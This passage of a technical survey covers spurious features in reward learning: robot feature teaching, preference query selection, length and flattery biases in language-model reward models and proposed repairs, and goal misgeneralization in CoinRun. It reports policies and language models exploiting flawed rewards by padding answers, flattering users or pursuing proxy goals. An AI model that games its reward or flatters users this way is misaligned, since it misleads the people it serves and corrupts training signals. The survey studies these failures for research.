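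4. The robot adds the feature to its reward and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

On a physical robot arm, the learned features were close to those an expert user had intended, and the rewards generalised better than rewards learned from demonstrations and raw measurements.

The problem with the spoon can also arise with traces. If a person teaches "distance from the mouth" only with traces that lead away from the front of the face, a network that learns d will fit them as well as one that learns \|d\|. Bobu and colleagues advise users to move away from the object in all directions and from different heights, which would rule out d. When they gave the network both the robot's joint positions and its hand orientation, spurious correlations between these inputs made training surprisingly difficult, so they reported results with only one or the other.

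In a longer version of this work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach the robot every feature from scratch before showing it how to combine them. This usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features. Because of the pandemic, the novices worked online with a simulated arm, which probably made their traces worse.

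### Comparing new behaviour, or penalising it

If the comparisons miss places the policy will go, the natural remedy is to compare the policy's own attempts, as Christiano and colleagues did. A single comparison between d = 1 and d = −2 contradicts the reward −d.

Tien and colleagues tried a version of this remedy. They took ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier recordings, and added the results to the dataset. They then trained the reward model and the policy a little further and repeated the cycle 50 times. The reward model still had a very low test error, and the policy still did badly. This is surprising, because one well-placed comparison should reveal a lot. One possible explanation is that the policy and the reward model both started from a bad solution and changed too little in each round. They describe the test as preliminary, so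 it is weak evidence against the approach in general.

They also tried to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. They trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in the comparison data from those that earlier policies had produced during reinforcement learning. They used it to estimate how far a new policy had moved from the data, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the penalty made performance worse.

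Tien and colleagues explain that the policy could also exploit the classifier. Because the classifier stayed fixed during training, the policy could move to behaviour that differed from the recordings in ways the classifier failed to detect. GAIL, described in the previous section, avoids this weakness by retraining its classifier on the policy's latest behaviour. Tien and colleagues still expect that another form of penalty could work.

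### Choosing which attempts to compare

When a robot cannot make new attempts, researchers can only choose which recorded attempts to compare. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a benchmark for this situation, Confusing Minigrid, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In its six tasks, an agent on a small grid walks to a goal cell, walks to a door or picks up a key.

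In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. In good recordings the agent stops at the goal, so calm water correlates with success. But a policy that maximises calm water can stop anywhere. In the other three tasks, usually the goal is in the same place, the right door is in the upper wall or the key is yellow. These correlations hold 90 percent of the time in training and disappear in the test.

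The query method, called IMPEC, puts recorded attempts in order from best to worst.

1. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which represents a whole range of plausible weights instead of one set. The program draws ten versions of the network from that range.
2. For each attempt not yet in the order, it calculates how much the attempt's true rank would reveal about which version is right, and selects the attempt with the highest value.
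3. A rater compares this attempt with a few of those already in the order, until its place is clear.
4. The program adds every comparison that follows from that place. If the new attempt is better than the fifth, it is also better than the sixth, seventh and all later ones.

Suppose two versions of the network are equally plausible, one with the reward −d and the other with −\|d\|. Both give the same rank to every attempt in front of the face, so ranking another such attempt would give no information about which version is correct. An attempt behind the head would rank near the top under one version and lower under the other, so its rank would give one bit of information. If the recordings contain even one such attempt, the program should select it early.

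Step 4 gets more labelled pairs from each answer. Ordering 30 attempts takes at most 119 answers if each new attempt is placed by repeatedly halving the sorted list, and the finished order determines how all 435 pairs compare. But one wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong half of the list and mislabel many pairs. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their labels fairly low and name this sensitivity to wrong answers as a limitation.

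The table gives the average true return over five training runs, with the spread. Ordinary training and IMPEC used the same total number of answers from the rater, 300 on the easier tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The last column gives the probability of an advantage at least this large arising by chance.

| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
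| Empty | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Usual place of the goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Upper wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

Results for ordinary comparisons varied widely because some runs learned the right reward and others learned the spurious one from the same kind of data. IMPEC mainly reduced the number of failures. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with ordinary comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Two older methods that choose informative pairs without keeping an order were often no better than random selection.

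Ordinary training still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 its results became as consistent as IMPEC's with 300. This fits the design of the benchmark, since the data contain some counterexamples to every spurious feature and a larger sample includes more of them. IMPEC cannot add counterexamples that are missing from the data.

### Asking for the reason

A rater usually knows why one attempt was better, and asking takes little effort. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the rater's answer to create new comparisons. Suppose a person prefers a large red box to a small blue one and says that size was what mattered. The method treats colour as irrelevant, swaps the colours and adds a comparison in which the large blue box beats the small red one. Colour then no longer predicts the choice across the two comparisons. If k features are irrelevant,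 swapping them in every combination gives up to 2ᵏ − 1 extra comparisons from one answer.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, where it found accurate rewards with fewer comparisons than ordinary training. People in a study did not find the extra questions significantly more work. However, each choice in these tasks was a single decision, and the reward was a weighted sum of named features listed with each option. A robot's camera does not provide such a list. The method also treats anything a person leaves out as irrelevant, so if someone forgets to mention a feature, the model learns to ignore it.

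Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, present ReCouPLe, a method that does not need named features. A network turns each attempt into a list of numbers, φ. A fixed language model turns the task description and the reason for the rater's choice, such as "the cube is larger", into lists θ and ψ of the same length. The reward is the dot product φ · θ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it. Training requires the part along ψ to predict the rater's choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference between the rewards that the two attempts get from the remainder.

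Suppose that size lies along the reason's direction and colour at right angles to it. A large red cube gets 1 for size and 3 for colour, and a small blue cube gets 0 for both, so the model correctly ranks the large red cube higher, 4 to 0. If we swap the colours, the large blue cube gets 1 and the small red cube gets 3, so the model ranks them wrongly. The penalty on the original pair is the squared difference between the colour contributions, (3 − 0)² = 9. Training can remove it only by making colour contribute equally to both cubes, and the large cube then scores higher whatever its colour.

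This example assumes that the network represents size, not colour, along the reason's direction. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, the training loss doesn't ensure this, because redness would predict the choice just as well. In the tests, however, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick or pull it and blue when it had to push or place it. All four tasks had the same reason, and size is the simplest feature that fits them all.

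The table gives the share of comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly from camera images after the colours were swapped.

| Reward model | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| All four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four tasks, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the first model clearly followed colour on Pick and Pull. Training on all four tasks together removed much of the error even without reasons, because colour had opposite meanings in different tasks. Adding reasons removed most of the remaining error. Reasons helped less when the model received numerical measurements instead of images, and on Pull the version with reasons did slightly worse than the one without (86.0 against 90.7 percent).

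Raters may not have to explain every choice. In a test with two tasks and numerical measurements, accuracy on Pick with swapped colours was 82.0 percent when every comparison came with a reason and 78.3 percent when only a quarter did. A model trained on Pick alone without reasons reached 54.0 percent.

Hwang and colleagues used a program to generate both the choices and the reasons, and they name unreliable human explanations as an open problem. They report that policies trained on the new rewards succeeded more often than policies trained on the alternatives. Those policies learned from recorded attempts scored by the reward model, so they had less opportunity than Tien and colleagues' policies to discover unfamiliar behaviour that scored highly. A reason such as "the spoon is closer to the mouth" would not be enough to correct −d, because it identifies the distance as important but doesn't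 show what the reward should be behind the head.

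## Length, format and flattery in reward models for language models

Developers of language models also learn a reward from comparisons and then train the model to maximise it. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the answers usually differ in several ways. One may be more accurate and also longer, with more bullet points and a warmer tone.

Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that length correlated with raters' choices and with learned rewards, and that the trained models became wordy. That year, Sharma and colleagues found that reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones.

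### A companion of quality or a cause of the choice

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one long and one short, and choose the long one 70 percent of the time. They might be judging only accuracy, with the long answer more accurate in 70 percent of pairs because careful writers also write more. Alternatively, accuracy might be unrelated to length in these pairs, and the raters might simply like long answers. We could distinguish these cases by intervening on length. Padding an answer with harmless extra words would make raters more likely to choose it only in the second case.

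| | Raters who check accuracy | Raters who like length |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the long answer in ordinary pairs | 70% | 70% |
| Choose a padded copy over the original | 50% | 70% |

For the first group, length is only correlated with quality, so it is a spurious feature in the same sense as the brake lamp. For the second group, length causes the choice, so even a perfect causal analysis of the labels would keep it. Calling length spurious here requires a judgement about what the rating should measure. If it should measure accuracy, the raters are biased, but if it should record what people enjoy reading, length belongs in the reward.

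In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a trait as spurious if the expected *true* reward does not depend on it once the question and the answer's other traits are known. They acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully identify which traits are spurious.

Length can affect the learned reward even when raters care only about accuracy. Suppose the longer answer is more accurate in 70 percent of comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy check picks the more accurate answer only 80 percent of the time, whatever the lengths. When the check favours the short answer, the probability that this answer is better is (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63 percent. When it favours the long answer, the probability is 90 percent. The reward that best fits these probabilities gives the long answer a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, on top of what the check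 contributes. More comparisons would not remove this bonus, and a language model can increase its reward by padding its answers.

### Changing one trait at a time

To measure the bonus a reward model gives for a trait such as length, researchers ask a language model to rewrite an answer so that only that trait changes, then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. The rewrite may also change other traits. For example, the language model may correct the spelling while lengthening the text, and the difference in scores would then reflect both changes.

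*RATE* (2024) proposes correcting for a rewrite's unintended changes by rewriting the answer a second time to remove the trait, then comparing the two rewrites. Suppose an answer scores 3.0, and a rewrite meant to lengthen it also corrects its spelling. If the extra length is worth 0.2 and the better spelling 0.5, the longer rewrite scores 3.7, which suggests that length has an effect of 0.7. Rewriting it back to its old length gives 3.5, because the spelling stays corrected, so the difference between the two rewrites is 0.2, the true effect of length. The correction fails if the longer version also gained a useful fact that the second rewrite removes. *RATE* acknowledges that no ground truth exists for judging the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge them.

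Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this double rewriting to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges, using 100 questions per trait. Three people also compared each pair. The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5 percent of comparisons and the longer version in 60.1 percent. Averaged over the five traits, the models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of pairs.

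The human answers help to separate the two cases above. The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, in about 15 percent of pairs, and preferred lists about as often as people did. When only one answer in a pair of training examples had a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time, so they seem to have liked lists. Raters also slightly favoured answers with jargon in the training data (54.4 percent), but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs rewritten to test jargon. Jargon may therefore have accompanied something else that raters wanted. This evidence is indirect, because the people who judged the rewrites were not the ones who had labelled the training data.

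People chose the flattering version, which agreed with the user, about half the time. The reward models did so at a similar rate, but their choices still differed from people's on 40.6 percent of these pairs. The commercial judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, held content constant more strictly by using questions with checkable answers. They measured how often reward models ranked a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, both when the correct solution was concise (171 words on average) and when it was verbose (477 words). An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, ranked the correct solution higher much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, sometimes scoring a concise wrong solution above a verbose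 correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, so a model that ignored suggestions would score 0 in the first column below and 100 in the second.

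| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The second column shows that some errors in the first have causes other than agreement with the user. DeBERTa got about 40 percent of the questions wrong even when the user supplied the right answer, so any change to the question seems to disrupt its ranking. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never got these questions wrong, so its 58.3 percent in the first column is much clearer evidence that it rewards agreement.

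### New answer pairs

One fix is to add training comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted trait is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait, asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer with it, and labelled the chosen answer as better than the rewrite. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs and some ordinary ones. To use this method, engineers must identify the trait beforehand and be able to detect it and add it to an answer.

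These pairs do not isolate the trait, since the rejected answer was already worse before the rewrite. They can also train the reward model to penalise the trait rather than ignore it. Suppose the data have 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list, and the answer with the list is preferred in 655 of them. Adding 310 pairs in which that answer is rejected balances the counts, and adding any more makes a list predict rejection.

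The results fit this concern. The table shows how the reward models' disagreement with people changed, in percentage points.

| Trait | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattering agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Disagreement rose for the two traits that the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection.

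Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from the qualities that should matter.

1. A language model lists the qualities relevant to a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them. The improved version beats the original, and the original beats the damaged version.
3. A program attaches pairs of answers, both old and new, to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
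4. The reward model trains on the original comparisons and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss for a pair of answers labelled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. For example, a question about tax might be paired with two answers about exercise, one long and one short. Neither answer is useful, so any difference in their scores probably comes from length or style, and training reduces that difference.

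Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by paraphrasing. They explain that changing an answer's style can change its quality, and vice versa. A clearer explanation, for instance, is often longer. Attaching existing answers to another question avoids a further rewrite, but the loss doesn't stop a network from learning to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. Still, in the tests, each way of making ties improved average accuracy over training without ties.

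Crome does not need a list of unwanted traits, but it relies on a language model to list the wanted ones. The language model therefore decides what the rating should measure. If its list includes "clear formatting", for example, bullet points count as quality.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. A Bradley-Terry model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1 percent on it with ordinary training, 83.5 percent with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5 percent with Crome. Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety questions. Crome scored lower than RRM on the difficult chat questions in three of six configurations.

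### Taking length out of the score

Other fixes leave the comparisons unchanged and adjust the score. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount per word. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces this linear penalty with a small model that learns the curve relating length to reward.

A length correction can go wrong if engineers fit it to all questions together. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one question both score 1, and answers of 300 and 400 words to a harder question both score 3. Across all four answers, the score rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that slope removes the overall correlation, but each longer answer now scores 0.8 less than the shorter answer to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-tested a published correction on five reward models. The average size of the overall correlation fell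 from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four newer models now favoured short answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before.

Another design gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites ODIN, a 2024 method, as an example. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to the comparisons, while pushing the length output to follow the word count and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. Only the quality output is used to train the language model. Engineers only need to know that length is the problem and how to measure it. But if careful answers really are longer, forcing the correlation to zero removes some of the quality signal.

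Fein and colleagues instead remove length from the reward model's internal representation, h, a list of numbers computed from the question and answer. They average h over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, and the corrected representation is

h − (p · h) p.

The method needs examples with and without the trait, but it does not require knowing the form of the trait's effect on the reward. It narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. It did not work for agreement with the user. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only when it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses.

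### CausalRM

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, which does not require anyone to name the trait. An encoder turns h into two shorter lists, c with 128 numbers and n with 512. c is meant to hold what determines the reward, and n everything else. The invariance condition requires the reward to be statistically independent of n, and three further parts of the network help to achieve this.

- The reward output is a weighted sum of the numbers in c and has no access to n.
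- A decoder reconstructs h from c and n together, so the encoder cannot simply throw information away.
- An adversary tries to predict the rater's choice from n, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

The encoder minimises

preference loss + λ₁ × (bottleneck on c) + λ₂ × (reconstruction error) + λ₃ × (bottleneck on n) − λ₄ × (adversary's loss).

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from c. Each bottleneck penalizes storing information, as in the adversarial repair for the copycat problem.

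This objective separates features by whether they predict the choice, not by whether they cause it. If long answers win 70 percent of comparisons, length predicts the choice. The adversary then pushes length out of n, but the decoder still requires it, so it must be encoded in c. Only the bottleneck on c counteracts this, by discouraging information that adds little to the prediction. The reward can therefore satisfy the invariance condition and still depend on length.

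Yang and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores varied with length by grouping the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length. CausalRM's average score barely varied between groups, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. However, the test did not hold content fixed, and harder problems may need longer solutions.

Their test of "sycophantic" bias used a planted phrase rather than agreement with a user's opinion. They added the phrase to the start of 80 percent of chosen answers and 20 percent of rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had it, that was the chosen answer 94 percent of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 points for InfoRM, which has a bottleneck but no split into c and n, and 1.7 points for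 CausalRM. The bottleneck may therefore account for much of the protection.

### Whether the trained language model improves

A better reward model is useful only if it improves the language model trained on it. *RATE* cautions that the link between a reward model's sensitivity to a trait and the trained model's behaviour is unclear. Yang and colleagues measured both on mathematics problems. The table includes GoalRM, another earlier method. "New" problems come from datasets that the reward models were not trained on.

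| Reward model | Its accuracy, familiar | Trained model's accuracy, familiar | Its accuracy, new | Trained model's accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM's gains carried over to the language model trained on it, but ranking accuracy predicted the outcome poorly for the other reward models. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model, yet the language model trained on it got far worse and often failed to give the final answer in the required format. GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on new problems, but training on it produced a much better language model.

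In open-ended dialogue, the model trained with CausalRM beat the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 54.8 percent of comparisons and lost in 12.1 percent. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics scores because the judge was a language model, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three other language models used as judges favoured flattering answers.

Several other repairs improved results in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick to an ordinary reward model's in 44.8 percent of cases, and preferred the ordinary model's pick in 21.9 percent. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Selection is a milder test than training, because the language model does not change and so cannot learn to exploit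 the reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used reinforcement learning, and reports that penalising a reward model's dependence on length during its training worked better than subtracting a length penalty afterwards.

Lamparth and colleagues show how a length penalty can do harm. They trained a small Llama model with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where a token is a word or part of a word. At λ = 8, a qualification of 30 tokens costs 2.4 points, so training removes it unless the reward model values it more than that. Reward models tend to value such hedging negatively: Fein and colleagues found that their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

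As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and agreement with users did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure shifted from length to confidence, which they call reward bias substitution. However, the rise in confidence is small, and some of the accuracy may have been lost because the shorter answers left out useful text.

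They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of benchmark answers can rule out such a failure, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The effect of a leftover preference depends on the language model that training starts from. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model produces each answer with probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β),

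where β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the repaired reward still gives confident answers 2 extra points. A starting model that sounds confident half the time ends up doing so 88 percent of the time, while one that sounds confident 1 percent of the time reaches only 7 percent. The reward model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs. They found that 12 were reported to improve the trained or selected answers with no sign of harm, but no report covered other traits well enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing each repair with at least two starting models and measuring the length, confidence and agreement of the resulting answers.

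## Telling causal confusion from reward unidentifiability and goal misgeneralization

A language model that pads its answers may have been trained on a flawed reward, or it may have generalised badly from a sound one. Researchers call such failures causal confusion, reward unidentifiability or goal misgeneralization, and often apply more than one of these terms to the same case. The video game CoinRun, in which a player runs from the left of a level past obstacles to a coin, illustrates the differences between them. Suppose the coin is usually at the right-hand end, so running to the end usually also gets the coin.

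- Reward unidentifiability is a property of a kind of data. Several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much engineers collect. If the coin *always* lies at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit every recording.
- Causal confusion is a property of a learner. It relies on a spurious feature in place of the true cause and fails once the correlation breaks. A reward model that scores players by how far right they get is confused, even if some of its training data could have corrected it.
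- Goal misgeneralization is a property of a policy that trained with a correct reward. In new situations it competently pursues the wrong goal. The game gave points only for the coin, and the policy still runs past it to the end.

### Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can show which is the true reward. The paper treats the use of the reward as another function, g, such as one that turns a reward function into its best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

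Potential shaping, the kind of reward shaping that AIRL separates out, produces many such pairs. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor and Φ must be zero where the game ends. For example, suppose a game has two states, Start and End. At Start, the player can wait, which earns 0, or run to End, which earns 1 and finishes the game. If γ is 0.9 and Φ(Start) is 5, the shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 for running and 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for waiting.

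| Plan | Total original reward | Total shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | 1 | −4 |
| Wait once, then run | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| Wait forever | 0 | −5 |

Running at once is still the best plan, because the shaped reward lowers every plan's total by exactly 5. This holds even though waiting earns more shaped reward on a single step.

Whether human feedback can reveal the shaping depends on what people compare. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two totals, so comparisons of whole games from the same start give the same probabilities under both rewards. Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two. A clip of running is preferred to a clip of waiting with probability 0.73 under the original reward and 0.03 under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's errors follow this formula, comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward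 for every step that can occur. If all the clips have the same length, however, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the probabilities.

Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. An expert who never errs reveals only which actions are best. An expert who errs at random, but makes worse errors less often, also reveals how much worse each action is than the best one. Even these demonstrations cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping.

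### When the ambiguity matters

For most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied, the ambiguity is harmless if engineers only want the best policy for the environment in which they learned the reward. The exception is error-free comparisons, which show the order of the outcomes but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose raters always rank three coins above one and one above none. If no coins are worth 0 and one coin is worth 1, three could be worth 3 or 1.5. A jump with an even chance of three coins or none is then worth 1.5 or 0.75, so the ranking does not determine whether the jump is better than one certain coin.

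A small change in how the engineers use the reward can make harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose they keep the shaped reward from the table but lower the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.87. Running still earns −4, but waiting forever now earns −0.5 / (1 − 0.87), or about −3.8, so the best policy never moves. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor, however small, rewards that fit the same data can be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

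Changed dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time. One reward gives 2 for landing and 0 for falling, while another gives 1 either way. Under both, a jump earns 1 on average, so a player who could earn 1.5 by walking should walk. If an update to the game makes every jump succeed, the first reward favours jumping and the second still favours walking. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the original data perfectly and still give any average value to the actions whose outcomes have changed. This result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, which is why Fu and colleagues could give guarantees for rewards that depend only on the current state.

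Even if the game's physics and the discount factor stay the same, the rewards "get the coin" and "reach the end" favour different behaviour once somebody moves the coin. The red mat that always covered the robot's goal is a similar case.

### A coin at the end in 95 or 100 percent of comparisons

Suppose a rater compares pairs of games and always prefers the one in which the player got the coin. In 95 percent of pairs, the coin is at the end, and one player reaches it while the other dies on the way. In the other 5 percent, the coin is in the middle, and one player takes it while the other runs past it to the end. A reward for getting the coin predicts every choice, while a reward for reaching the end predicts only 95 percent of them, so the data are enough to tell the two rewards apart.

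A learner can still miss it, as some of Chen and colleagues' reward models did. With only 50 comparisons, there is an 8 percent chance that the coin is at the end in all of them. The network may also fail to detect the coin reliably. If it misidentifies which player got the coin in one pair in ten, the odds are the same as for the brake lamp and the noisy pedestrian detector, so the reward that fits best favours running to the end. More comparisons would help in the first case but not in the second, which requires a network that detects the coin more reliably or an input that shows it more clearly.

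If the coin is at the end in every comparison, both rewards predict every choice, and so does any weighted average of them. Which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights and how easily it detects each feature. If it learns to reward reaching the end, the failure is an example of both causal confusion and unidentifiability. If it happens to learn to reward the coin, there is no causal confusion, but the reward is still unidentifiable from these data. The shaped reward is also unidentifiable from comparisons of whole games, although it involves no spurious feature.

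### A correct reward and a policy that ignores the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on CoinRun with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the policies still avoided monsters and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

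They call this goal misgeneralization because the policy remained competent. A policy that gets stuck or moves at random in a new level has a capability failure instead. To tell the two apart, they compare how probable the policy's path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised one route and then got lost. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the policy's behaviour.

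Counting coins can hide the failure, because a player who runs to the end often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their policy got 59.1 percent of the randomly placed coins, while a program that only moved or jumped right got 55.5 percent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their policy earned almost the same reward as before.

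Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. Both relied on a spurious feature, although the reward was correct.

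A reward for reaching the end would have given the same points as the reward for the coin in every training level, so Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning. In practice, though, engineers with the true reward can move the coin and the game will still score every attempt correctly, while engineers with a learned reward need new human judgements first.

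Goal misgeneralization can also occur when training reveals the true reward. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it, and shields protect it from monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. It had never earned a point for a shield, so its experience contained evidence against the goal of collecting shields. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved correctly.

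### Moving the coin during training

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin randomly within the last 20 percent of each level, and their policy learned to find it anywhere.

The 2 percent figure does not hold in every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. The mouse still headed for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of training levels. In a similar game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

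They also explain why a few such levels may not be enough. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 2 percent of levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can therefore end with that policy.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so such levels come up more often. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tested succeeded when such levels made up 1 percent of the levels. But in a more complex game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly. The approach requires a correct reward in the rare levels and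 a way to produce those levels.

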